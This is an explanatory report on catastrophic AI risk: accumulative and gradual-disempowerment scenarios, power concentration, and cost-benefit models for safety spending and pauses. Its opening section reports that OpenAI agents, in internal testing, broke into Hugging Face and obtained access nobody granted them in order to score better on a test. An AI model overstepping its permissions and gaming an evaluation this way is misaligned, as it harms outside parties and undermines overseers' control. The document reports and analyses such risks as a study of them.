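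None of these models was superintelligent, so the incidents show that developers can lose control of systems well below that level and fail to notice for some time. OpenAI missed several warning signs in the weeks before the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reports that the behaviour first appeared in May and that OpenAI concluded the breach was as much a failure of alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intend) as of security.

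But the published accounts of these incidents describe exposed data, altered records and costly investigations, with no deaths or injuries, so they are not examples of mass harm. OpenAI stopped the agents and then paused some of its training. The incidents also don't show how often agents behave like this. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic could be investigating tens of thousands of breaches, but that figure is unconfirmed.

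The incidents do bear on an older dispute about what a dangerous AI would be like. In *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky*, Salib and Goldstein (2025) argued that language models don't behave like the single-minded machines in the classic arguments, because they pick up roughly human goals by imitating human text. But Salib and Goldstein warned that newer models are also trained with rewards for correct answers to checkable problems, which could push them back towards strange and harmful strategies. Breaking into another company to do better on a test fits that warning, although a few incidents can't establish the cause.

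At worst, an agent with access to a power grid, a weapons system or a large bank might pursue its task in a similar way and cause many deaths or a financial crisis before anyone stopped it. The least certain part of this scenario is whether an agent would have such access. That doubt is less reassuring than it used to be, because agents have now obtained access that nobody gave them. Still, none of the outside systems named in these reports could kill people on a large scale.

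### Damage that accumulates

AI might also do severe harm without any one system doing anything catastrophic. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes an *accumulative* hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's ability to cope until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. The paper contrasts this with the *decisive* hypothesis, in which a superintelligence abruptly wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects.

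Kasirzadeh illustrates the second hypothesis with a story set in 2040. Fake media have made public debate almost impossible, surveillance has eroded trust in governments, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments can't coordinate a response because they are overwhelmed at home. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. A healthier society might have recovered from the blackout, so the earlier damage helped cause what followed.

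No AI system in the story has to be superintelligent, and several of the harms are larger versions of ones that already occur. There is evidence for some parts of the story, such as fraud and sexual deepfakes, but hardly any for how they would combine.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and gives COVID-19 as an example of a local crisis that became a global one. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread, but most economies recovered within a few years, so it is poor evidence that the damage would be permanent. Permanence is the weakest part of her argument, but only an existential catastrophe requires it. She also allows for a weaker version in which accumulated damage leads to a lesser catastrophe, which would still be a severe harm.

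Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen make a more modest claim about AI that existed in 2022 or was close to existing. They call such AI an existential *risk factor*, meaning something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or leaves people less able to respond, without necessarily causing one. For instance, competition over AI could make war between nuclear powers more likely, and recommendation algorithms that spread false claims about vaccines could make a pandemic worse.

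Even a small effect of this kind could matter. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a nuclear war that would kill 100 million people, and tension over AI raises it to 1.1%. That adds 100,000 expected deaths a year. But if AI also improved communication between the two sides and lowered the chance by the same amount, the effects would cancel out. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen do not try to estimate the net effect, so they show that AI could raise these risks, but not whether it does so on balance.

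### Gradual loss of human influence

People might also lose control of their future while the economy is booming. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the reasons governments and companies serve people. One is that people vote and choose what to buy. Another, easier to overlook, is that institutions need people. States need taxpayers and soldiers, and firms need workers, who then spend their wages. About 60% of American GDP pays for labour.

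If AI did most of this work better or more cheaply, that need would disappear. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted. Firms that kept people in charge would lose business to firms that didn't. Voters might try to protect human jobs, but companies that had grown rich from AI could use their money to influence politics and culture. This is why Kulveit and colleagues think people might notice the problem and still fail to stop it.

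They describe two possible economic outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people remain well off, perhaps through government payments, but have less and less say over what the economy produces. In *absolute disempowerment*, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, people struggle to meet basic needs, and at worst humanity could die out.

The argument requires AI that outcompetes people in almost everything society needs, but not a sudden jump in capability or AI that plots against people. Such AI need not be superintelligent, since a system can replace a worker by being cheaper without being much better. This is still a far stronger assumption than the one behind the fear of cyberattacks.

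Employment figures so far show little sign of the process. The dispute about young workers concerns a few occupations, and Kulveit and colleagues note that labour's share of American GDP has been remarkably stable for over a century. The weakest step in the argument is from losing economic importance to losing political power. Pensioners do little paid work but have a great deal of political influence. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live in states that depend on other people's work, and that no society has yet tried to do without human work.

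Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. leave out resistance. In their scenarios, he says, each change reinforces the next and society moves towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although people have often organised to change how a technology develops. He overstates this a little, because Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries and Kulveit et al. explain why resistance might fail. But neither work shows that it would.

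Resistance might not make the future safer, either. Jedlička himself expects that conflict over AI, provoked by what people think is coming, could be one of the most serious disruptions. *Gradual Disempowerment* is also hard to turn into rules for developers. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which maps the steps in several possible disasters, places most of the remedies for gradual disempowerment at later steps, in managing how society adopts AI and ensuring people's needs are met.

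### Concentration of power

AI could also help a few people take power from everyone else. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen say that AI surveillance has spread through autocracies and democracies faster than laws to control it. They also worry about technology companies' leverage over governments. In 2021, when Australia proposed a law to make platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted news on its site there and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine. The companies and the government eventually reached an agreement, so the companies' leverage had limits.

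The worst plausible outcome is a repressive regime that nobody can remove. If it lasted forever, it would count as an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived. Facial recognition and automated monitoring can make repression easier, but probably not permanent. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even the worst governments in history relied on people, which gave those people some influence. A dictator needs soldiers who will fire on a crowd when ordered. AI that could replace soldiers and officials would remove that check without having to be smarter than the people it replaced.

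Permanence is again the weakest part of the argument, because a regime can still fall to foreign rivals or to its own factions. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen tentatively rank this route below tension between states, since in their diagram it leads to only one kind of existential risk. They call such conclusions highly uncertain, and the number of arrows in a diagram is weak evidence of the size of a danger. Safety audits would be of limited use here, because a secret police force could still make effective use of a model that passed every test.

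### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue against drastic measures partly because they expect AI to spread slowly. By "normal" they mean that AI is like electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades because people and institutions had to reorganise around them. They don't mean that it is harmless. They expect adoption to be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous, which would give people time to find faults.

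Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power. A clever system can do little without access to important things, and they think people will demand proof of reliability in less important work before granting that access. People can also limit a system's permissions, monitor it and build in ways to shut it down. Narayanan and Kapoor favour defences against misuse that are outside the model. A model can't distinguish a persuasive e-mail meant for marketing from one meant for fraud, so they would rely more on e-mail filters than on training the model to refuse.

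The biology trial fits this view, because models that did very well on written biology tests gave novices little measurable help in a laboratory. Slow adoption would also give people more time to respond to gradual disempowerment, although a slow change can still be hard to reverse.

The Hugging Face breach fits less well. During internal tests, OpenAI's agents obtained access that nobody had decided to give them, so slow adoption by customers offered no protection. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that OpenAI had neglected ordinary security and that better isolation would have contained the agents. That is probably part of the explanation, but if OpenAI is right that alignment also failed, developers need to understand why their models behave this way as well as build stronger barriers.

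### The argument from human frailty

Some critics of existential risk put the emphasis on people's failings. Swoboda and colleagues collected versions of this view from the media and reconstructed it as an argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. AI poses an existential risk only in combination with human frailty, such as ignorance, recklessness or malice.
2. Reducing the relevant frailties would therefore reduce the risk.
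3. There are good reasons to reduce those frailties anyway.
4. So there is little need to spend much on scenarios about superintelligence or an AI takeover.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt the first step. Several researchers working separately might each behave sensibly and still produce results that are dangerous when combined. A defender could call their failure to coordinate a human frailty too, but if every harm from technology counts as human frailty, the claim is trivially true and doesn't help anyone decide what to fix.

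Swoboda and colleagues accept that reducing human error and malice would reduce many serious risks, but they find no good support for the conclusion that little else is needed. The argument includes no reason why people can't work on both human failings and takeover scenarios, and studying the scenarios may be the best way to learn which failings matter. It may also be impossible to correct those failings well enough, since leading experts disagree so widely about AI risk that at least some of them must be badly wrong.

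In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI failed to act on the warning signs. That was a human failing, but its staff could only recognise a warning sign if they understood what models like these might do, so research into the models' behaviour would have helped to correct the error. The argument also gives little support to anyone who wants to dismiss AI safety altogether, because it assumes that people could do serious harm with AI long before anyone builds a superintelligence.

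## Calculating whether a safety measure is worth its cost

An engineered pandemic or an attack on a power grid may be worth paying to prevent even if it is unlikely. Governments make similar decisions about flood walls, aircraft parts and drinking water. Many use cost-benefit analysis, in which officials put a money value on the harm a measure would prevent and compare it with the measure's cost. A sceptic who applies this method to AI has to estimate how likely a disaster is, and an advocate has to estimate how much the proposed measure would reduce that likelihood.

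### Pricing a small risk of death

The *value of a statistical life* is the amount people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death, scaled up to one death averted. It is not the amount a person would accept in exchange for certain death. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the value of a statistical life in this group is $10 million.

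Economists estimate the figure by asking people, or by observing what they pay for things like bicycle helmets and how much extra employers must pay for dangerous work. The US Department of Transportation currently uses $14.2 million, up from $9.1 million in 2012 because prices and incomes have risen. The examples below use $10 million, a common round figure in US policy, unless they give another.

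The figure is less reliable for large risks. At the same rate, people who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk. That is more than the average American produces in a year, and many people could not raise it.

Analysts also *discount* later benefits, or count them for less, partly because money spent now could have earned a return elsewhere and partly because people prefer to benefit sooner. A benefit B that arrives in t years, discounted at a yearly rate r, is worth B / (1 + r)ᵗ today.

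US government guidance from 2023 set the discount rate r at 2%, but the White House budget office rescinded that guidance in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. The older rates are 3% and 7%, as the Environmental Data and Governance Initiative's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* explains. If a life is valued at $10 million, saving one ten years from now is worth $8.2 million today at 2%, $7.4 million at 3% and $5.1 million at 7%. Even the highest rate only about halves the benefit over a decade, but over a century it reduces $10 million to about $11,500. The choice of rate therefore matters much more when the calculation includes future generations.

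### The break-even rule

A measure passes a cost-benefit test if

Δp × H > C

where Δp is the cut in the probability of a harm, H is the size of the harm in money and C is the cost of the measure, including any good it prevents. Dividing both sides by H gives Δp > C / H. The right-hand side is the *break-even risk reduction*, the smallest cut in probability that makes the measure worth its cost. For a harm that happens every year anyway, the equivalent is the smallest share of it that the measure must prevent.

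The following illustrative table compares a measure's cost of $1 billion a year with four harms of very different sizes.

| Harm | Size | Reduction needed to justify $1 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| A diffuse harm that occurs every year | $20 billion a year | 5% of the harm |
| One event that does economic damage | $100 billion | 1 percentage point off its yearly probability |
| One event that kills a million people | $10 trillion | 0.01 percentage points (1 in 10,000) |
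| One event that kills all 340 million Americans | $3,400 trillion | about 0.00003 percentage points (1 in 3.4 million) |

Nobody would have to pay the dollar value of the last harm, which looks absurd because it is more than a hundred times the country's yearly output. The measure costs about $3 per American, which is what a person would pay to avoid a 1 in 3.4 million risk of death at $10 million a life.

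The bottom row shows why calling such an event "very unlikely" isn't enough to reject the measure. If the yearly chance were 1 in 10,000, the measure would only have to remove about 0.3% of that risk to be worth its cost. But a sceptic who puts the chance at 1 in 10 million can't justify the measure on these grounds even if it works perfectly, because the whole risk is smaller than the reduction needed.

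The requirement in the top row is harder to meet than it looks. A $1 billion measure would cost more than it saved even if it prevented all of the $893 million in AI-linked losses that the FBI counted for 2025. Using the Consumer Federation of America's much less certain estimate of $6.3 billion, the measure would have to prevent about 16% of losses to break even.

Most measures act on several harms at once, though, and the benefits add up. Suppose a system of incident reports and audits prevented 2% of the $20 billion harm, worth $400 million, and also cut the chance of the event that kills a million people by 0.006 percentage points, worth $600 million. Together these benefits would equal the system's cost, although neither would be enough alone. Someone who cares mainly about fraud or mainly about pandemics might therefore be wrong to reject the system after counting only that harm.

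### A package against three catastrophes

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply the method to a ten-year package of US government measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and they expect the package to lower the chance of one this decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation then has four steps:

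1. The world's population should stay below 9 billion over the period, so an American's chance of dying in such an event is at least 5/9. Cutting the probability of the event by 0.1 points lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
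4. Discounted at 7% for ten years, $1.27 trillion is worth $646 billion today.

They put the cost at under $400 billion, so the package passes the cost-benefit test. Several of their assumptions make it harder to pass. They treat all the costs as falling at the start and all the benefits as arriving at the end, and they give no value to foreigners' lives or to preventing smaller disasters. With the values they consider more realistic (a 0.5-point cut, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate), the benefit is about $8 trillion, more than 20 times the cost.

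The argument doesn't rely on longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive. The benefit from those years alone is $517 billion.

The result is much closer if we value each year of healthy life, as health economists often do, instead of each whole life. At $100,000 a year, Shulman and Thornley's cautious estimate of the benefit comes to about $412 billion, barely above the cost. At $50,000, a threshold that American analysts often cite for medical treatments, the benefit would be about half that, less than the package's cost. They reply that the $50,000 figure has no principled basis and dates from the mid-1990s. That seems right, but the cautious estimate still comfortably exceeds the cost only if one accepts the higher values that agencies use for accidents and pollution.

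The weakest input is the 0.1-point cut in risk. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a vast number of worlds that fit what we know about ours, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates to put the combined risk at about 1.85% a decade, so the package would have to remove roughly an eighteenth of it. That is plausible, but it is a judgement that they don't support with any measurement.

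### The part of the package that concerns AI

The calculation also combines three dangers, and AI accounts for very little of the spending. Shulman and Thornley's itemised costs come to $319.6 billion, of which about $300 billion goes on preventing pandemics, for instance by monitoring waste water for new pathogens. They allow up to $10 billion each for nuclear risk and for AI safety and governance. They don't divide the 0.1-point cut among the three dangers.

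Someone who thought AI posed no danger could therefore accept nearly the whole package. Shulman and Thornley argue that the pandemic measures would be worth their cost even if future outbreaks were no worse than COVID-19, which by one estimate cost the United States $16 trillion. Reducing the yearly chance of another such outbreak by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures would cost.

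The AI part needs its own test, and the break-even rule supplies one. If a 0.1-point cut is worth $646 billion, a cut of 100 points (preventing an otherwise certain catastrophe) would be worth $646 trillion. So the break-even reduction for $10 billion is

$10 billion / $646 trillion ≈ 0.0000155

or about 1 in 65,000 over the decade. With the Department of Transportation's current $14.2 million a life and a 3% discount rate, it falls to about 1 in 190,000.

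Ord puts the existential risk from AI at 10% over a century, or about 1% a decade if the risk is constant. On that estimate, a $10 billion programme of research and governance would have to remove about 0.15% of the decade's risk to be worth its cost. If Ord's figure is a hundred times too high, the programme would have to remove about 15%, which is a lot to expect of $10 billion. A reader who puts the risk over a decade below 1 in 65,000 should reject this argument for the programme, even if the programme would remove all of that risk.

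Ord's estimate assumes that developers might build AI that matches humans in general ability, but the break-even figure doesn't depend on how the catastrophe happens. A pandemic that a terrorist designed with a chatbot's help would count the same as a takeover by a superintelligence if it killed as many people. The figure does depend heavily on the number of deaths. If the worst realistic outcome were an event that killed a million Americans, the same $10 billion would have to cut its probability by about 0.28 percentage points, or 1 in 360, over the decade to break even.

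### Jones's model of how much to spend

Shulman and Thornley test one package of safety measures at one price. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones tries to find the best amount to spend. He starts with the United States' response to COVID-19, which gave up about 4% of GDP by limiting economic activity when the disease killed roughly 0.3% of those at risk. Many experts think AI is at least as dangerous as COVID-19. Removing a 1% risk of death would be worth $100,000 per person, or about 5% of GDP a year when spread over 20 years.

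That sum is the most anyone should pay to remove the whole risk. To find out how much to spend when spending works imperfectly, Jones models a person with income y who spends x on safety and consumes the rest, c = y − x. With probability δ(x), AI kills everyone at the end of the period. Otherwise the person goes on to a future worth V. She chooses x to make

u(c) + (1 − δ(x))βV

as large as possible. Here u(c) is the satisfaction she gets from consumption and β discounts the future. An extra dollar of safety costs her u′(c), the satisfaction she would have had from consuming it. It gains her −δ′(x)βV, the fall in risk times the value of the future it protects. At the best level of spending the two are equal:

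u′(c) = −δ′(x)βV

This is the model's *first-order condition*. Multiplying both sides by x and dividing by u′(c)c turns it into

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

where s is the share of income she spends on safety. The elasticity η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and v is the value of her remaining life as a multiple of her consumption. Jones sets v at 180, which is $10 million divided by yearly consumption of $56,000. With a risk of 1% and a guess of 0.01 for η, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 1.8%. He concludes that spending at least 1.8% of GDP could be optimal.

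For more exact answers he needs a curve that shows how the risk responds to money:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

The risk without any spending is δ₀, and φ is the share of it that money can remove. In Jones's baseline, δ₀ is 1%, φ is one half, and the risk arrives after ten years. Spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, and each additional dollar would remove less.

The table gives his results for three levels of risk. The last two columns, which are not in his paper, follow from his results if GDP per person is $85,000 and a life is worth $10 million.

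| Risk without spending | Optimal spending (share of GDP, every year for ten years) | Risk that remains | Cost per person over ten years | Value of the risk reduction per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% | $71,000 | $11,000 |
| 1% (baseline) | 15.8% | 0.67% | $134,000 | $33,000 |
| 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% | $197,000 | $80,000 |

Since all these inputs are uncertain, Jones also ran 10 million simulations. He randomly drew the risk from 0 to 2%, the removable share from 0 to 100%, and the value of life from $5 million to $15 million. He also varied the effectiveness of spending and the time available. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. When he let the risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

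The zeros occur when the first dollar already costs more than it gains. With Jones's curve, that happens roughly when

ξ × T × φ × δ₀ × v < 1

where ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate (0.5) and T is the number of years until the danger arrives (10). By then the person is ten years older, so v falls to about 120 after discounting. With φ at 0.5, the left-hand side is 300 × δ₀, and spending stops being optimal when the risk is below about 0.33%. The formula uses an approximation, and without it the threshold is about 0.24%. So even on Jones's own terms, someone who puts the risk at 0.2% and accepts his other baseline values should spend nothing.

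### A mismatch in the units

In every row of the table, people pay far more than the risk reduction is worth to them, as the last two columns show. At the baseline, each person gives up $134,000 for a benefit of $33,000, which can't be optimal for a selfish person.

The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. Jones measures spending as a share of ten years' income, so 15.8% means 1.58 years of GDP, but he measures the value of life in single years of consumption. 120 years of consumption is only 12 ten-year periods' worth, so using 120 overstates the value of safety relative to its cost by a factor of ten. The problem is easy to check in Jones's slides from August 2025, which keep the same values and give the baseline as "Spending a year's GDP reduces risk from 1% to 0.75%". At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 a person, but a year's GDP is about $85,000 a person.

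With consistent units, the risk above which spending is justified is ten times higher, about 2.4% (3.3% with the approximation). The baseline risk of 1% would then justify no spending. Most of the simulations, in which the risk never exceeds 2%, would probably give zero as well. A risk of 5%, the lower of the two medians that Jones cites from a survey of AI researchers, would justify spending the 8.3% of GDP that he derives from a risk of 0.5%.

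This changes the size of the sums but not what they depend on. The model doesn't refer to superintelligence. Jones considers both a superintelligent system that people can't control and "bad actors" who use AI to design a deadly virus, and the calculation is the same for either. It also doesn't depend on concern for future people, because V includes only the person's own future. Adding a future population as large as today's raises Jones's baseline answer from 15.8% to 29.5%, but the answer is already large without it.

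Spending on this scale does depend on a substantial risk of mass death. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones said that "Even if the probability is 1%", large and meaningful action would be worthwhile. But under his own assumptions about effectiveness, and with consistent units, such action is worthwhile only if the risk is much higher.

Jones's more modest suggestion is easier to defend. In the August slides, he calls it straightforward to justify spending about $100 billion a year, a third of 1% of GDP. Over ten years that is $1 trillion, which would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of everyone in the country dying by about 0.03 percentage points, or 3% of a 1% risk. On Jones's curve, it would cut the risk by only 0.012 points. The first trillion dollars would therefore have to do two and a half times as well as the curve implies, and he has no evidence about where the curve should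 start. Economists often assume smooth curves like this because they are convenient. His describes what an entire country's output might achieve, so it is little help in judging whether the first few billion dollars of safety research would do much better.

### How far money reduces the risk

The economist Danial Lashkari questioned the same assumption in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*. With a 1% risk and Jones's cautious guess that 1% more spending lowers the risk by 0.01% of its size, optimal spending is about $1,000 a person, compared with about $14,000 in Jones's baseline. Most of the difference comes from effectiveness, because in the baseline 1% more spending lowers the risk by 0.275%, more than 27 times the cautious guess. Lashkari also put question marks beside the 0.01 figure.

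Other models rest on very different guesses. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) imagines an AI company that moves computing power from its customers to safety research. In one scenario, customers give up services worth about two months of normal use, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. That removes about a third of the risk, for a tiny fraction of what Jones assumes is needed to remove a quarter. Gan presents these figures as a conditional scenario built from risk judgements, not as estimates. A companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), states that the productivity of safety research is unknown. In its fitted model, each month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3% of every later hazard, which compounds to nearly two-thirds in a year. This value is fitted to the AI Futures Project's forecasts, so it reflects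 what those forecasters believe about safety research and can't confirm that they are right.

Direct evidence of how well a safety measure prevents catastrophe is hard to get because no AI catastrophe has happened. Researchers can measure whether a method makes a model refuse more dangerous requests or reveals a hidden goal planted in a test, but nobody knows how much that lowers the chance of millions of deaths. Compulsory incident reports would help a little, since they would show whether near misses become rarer after developers adopt a safeguard. That is a reason to introduce this cheap measure first, even for someone who mainly wants to fund research.

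Spending on safety could also be wasted or even increase the risk. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thought that *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, so more than a thousandfold) lacked an estimate of how much risk reduction a dollar buys. He pointed out that people in the field often accuse one another of making the danger worse, and worried that spending $100 billion a year might do net harm. Δp in the break-even rule would then be negative, and the spending would not be worth its cost however highly lives were valued.

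The best reason to hope for better returns on safety spending is that current spending is so low. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) puts spending on AI safety at close to zero percent of global GDP and cites an estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications concern safety. In a field that small, the most promising projects may still lack money, so the first few billion dollars could achieve much more than later ones. The same paper calculates that at risks of around 1%, society should be willing to pay at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid the danger. But spending that much on research wouldn't necessarily avoid it.

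### What governments pay in practice

In *Existential AI risk*, the economist Judith Chevalier (2025) accepts that society should invest significantly against AI risk, but doubts that governments value preventing extinction as highly as Jones does. She generously estimates that the United States has spent $3 billion on asteroid defence and lowered the ten-year chance of an asteroid wiping out its population by 1.2 in 100,000. For 340 million people, that saves about 4,080 lives in expectation, at roughly $0.75 million a life. Jones's equivalent figure is $7.5 million.

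If $0.75 million were the right value, Shulman and Thornley's whole package would be worth about $69 billion on their cautious assumptions, far less than it costs. To justify its cost, the AI part would need to cut the risk of catastrophe by about 1 in 7,000 instead of 1 in 65,000. A small research programme might still justify its cost, but much less easily.

Low spending doesn't prove that people place a low value on survival. Chevalier suggests that they may misunderstand very small probabilities, or that each country may hope another will pay, since deflecting an asteroid protects everyone. She thinks the second problem could be worse for AI, because if one country spends heavily on safety, a rival might use the opportunity to race ahead. She also suggests that people may truly consider extinction less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, and Lashkari asks whether the two are the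 same. It is hard to see why someone who cares only about people alive now should think a death matters less because everyone else dies too.

Passing a cost-benefit test also doesn't make a measure the best use of the money. Another commenter on the forum post compared the $10 million value of a life with charities that save lives in poor countries for about $5,000 each. At that price, $1 billion would save 200,000 people. A $1 billion AI measure would have to cut the probability of an event that killed everyone on Earth by about 1 in 40,000 to save as many people in expectation. That is a far larger reduction than the 1 in 3.4 million needed to pass the American test. This comparison matters for a donor who could give to either cause, though a government that means to spend the money on its own citizens' safety can set it aside.

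All these calculations assume that a government can buy safety without affecting AI development. Lashkari doubts this, because most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect development. The economist Joshua Gans goes further in *I think we will be ok*, arguing that the only current method for dealing with the risk from superintelligence is to slow the improvement of AI dramatically, and that this won't happen because the improvement has too much economic value. He overstates the first point, since researchers have other methods, though nobody knows how well they work. But to the extent that he is right, the main cost of safety would be the benefits lost by delaying better AI, most of which a research budget would leave out.

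## Deciding whether to slow or pause development

A pause in training needs a stronger case than audits or research funding does, because the benefits lost during the delay, such as new medicines, may be worth far more than any research budget.

Suppose frontier models would add half a percentage point a year to American growth, and a one-year pause left the country permanently a year behind. Output would be about $145 billion lower every year, a loss worth about $4.8 trillion today at a 3% discount rate. If a life is valued at $10 million, the pause would have to cut the chance of everyone in the country dying by about 0.14 percentage points to offset that loss. If the worst outcome were instead an event that killed a million people, the pause would have to cut the chance of that event by 48 percentage points.

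Anyone deciding on a pause therefore has to estimate five things:

1. How large the risk is if development continues at its present pace.
2. How fast the risk would fall during a delay, which depends on what people do with the time.
3. What benefits each year of delay would cost.
4. Whether people could reverse the harm once they noticed it.
5. Whether other developers and countries would also stop.

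### Trading extinction risk for growth

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. In his simpler model, a powerful AI raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. He admits that he made up the 1%. Society should keep running the AI as long as

δ × v ≤ g

where δ is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the growth rate and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States v is about 6, since a year of life is worth around $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000. A 1% risk therefore costs the equivalent of 6% of consumption, less than the 10% gain. A 2% risk costs 12%, so society should shut the AI down at once.

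As people get richer, v rises, because extra consumption adds less to their satisfaction while they would still lose everything by dying. At a 1% risk, society should stop when v reaches 10. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction, v reaches 10 after 40 years, when people consume 55 times as much and have run a one in three risk of extinction. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a total extinction risk of 4%.

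Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk at the start. The table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting for each of three possible benefits.

| Satisfaction from each doubling of consumption | Growth rises from 2% to 10% | Same growth, and life expectancy doubles to 200 years | Infinite consumption at once, no longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the same as the last | 35% | 57% | 93% |
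| Half as much as the last | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| A quarter as much as the last | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

In the lower two rows, even infinite consumption justifies little risk, because satisfaction has a limit. Longer life justifies much more, because people are trading one chance of dying against another. So someone who expects AI to cure most diseases should accept a much larger risk than someone who expects it only to make people richer. Poor people should also accept more risk than rich people, because extra consumption does more for them.

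This model compares using AI with never using it, though Jones notes that waiting until the risk is lower might be better than either. Houlden (2024) extended it to cover pauses. In August 2025 he reported an error in his code, which had compared only nearby timings and missed better ones further away. With the error corrected, pauses were optimal for some of the values he had tried.

### Slowing down without a threat of extinction

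A sceptic who rules out extinction might still have reason to go slowly. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a new technology that might cause a "disaster", which could be disinformation that damages democracy, mass unemployment or cyberattacks that disrupt production. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that some industries can't give up the technology once they depend on it, and that the damage grows with the technology's capabilities. Nobody knows at the start whether it will be harmful, but each year without a disaster makes one less likely.

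In their example, the initial probability of a disaster is 20%, and if one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability falls to about 8%, and after 40 to about 3%. The damage is one to five times an industry's output, and half of the industries that have adopted the new technology can't go back to the old one. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, the best plan takes about 40 years to reach full adoption. If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year instead, the best plan takes almost 60.

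The surprising result that a better technology should spread more slowly has two explanations. Its potential for damage also grows faster, and most of its benefits lie far in the future, so a short delay sacrifices little by comparison. The result applies more to full adoption than to the first steps. Under the paper's formula, the first industries adopt the faster-growing technology in about year 9, compared with about year 18 for the slower one.

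These delays are long partly because the example starts with the new technology no better than the old one, so waiting sacrifices almost nothing at first. If the slower-growing version were already 20% more productive than the old technology in year 0, the first industries should adopt it in about year 3 and the last in about year 35.

The model also concerns the use of a technology, not its development. Unregulated firms would adopt it too quickly because they bear only part of the damage, so Acemoglu and Lensman suggest letting industries with little potential for harm adopt freely while the most dangerous ones wait. That is a good argument for keeping AI agents out of power grids for now, but a much weaker one for pausing training.

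Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, argues that people may only discover harms through use, in which case going faster can be safer. Suppose the harm, if it is real, is three times the benefit, and the next period counts 90% as much as this one. Without learning, adoption is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is below a third. If people can try the technology and then give it up, it is worth trying even if the chance of harm is as high as 49%. (Gans's draft has a sign error in the formula for this threshold that would make it 90%.) If they can't give it up, adopting it everywhere at once is best only if the chance of harm is below about 21%.

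So reversibility matters a great deal. A company can withdraw a chatbot that gives bad advice, and may learn more about the problem from real users than from laboratory tests. But it cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. People also cannot learn from experience if the harm kills everyone.

### Counting only people alive now

Someone who expects superintelligence has more to gain from development as well as more to fear. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, since about 170,000 people die every day. He takes a person-affecting view, on which an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people, and he counts only people alive now.

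On average, people today have about 40 years left. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence could cut everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would raise life expectancy to about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone at once, launching gives people more years than never launching when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

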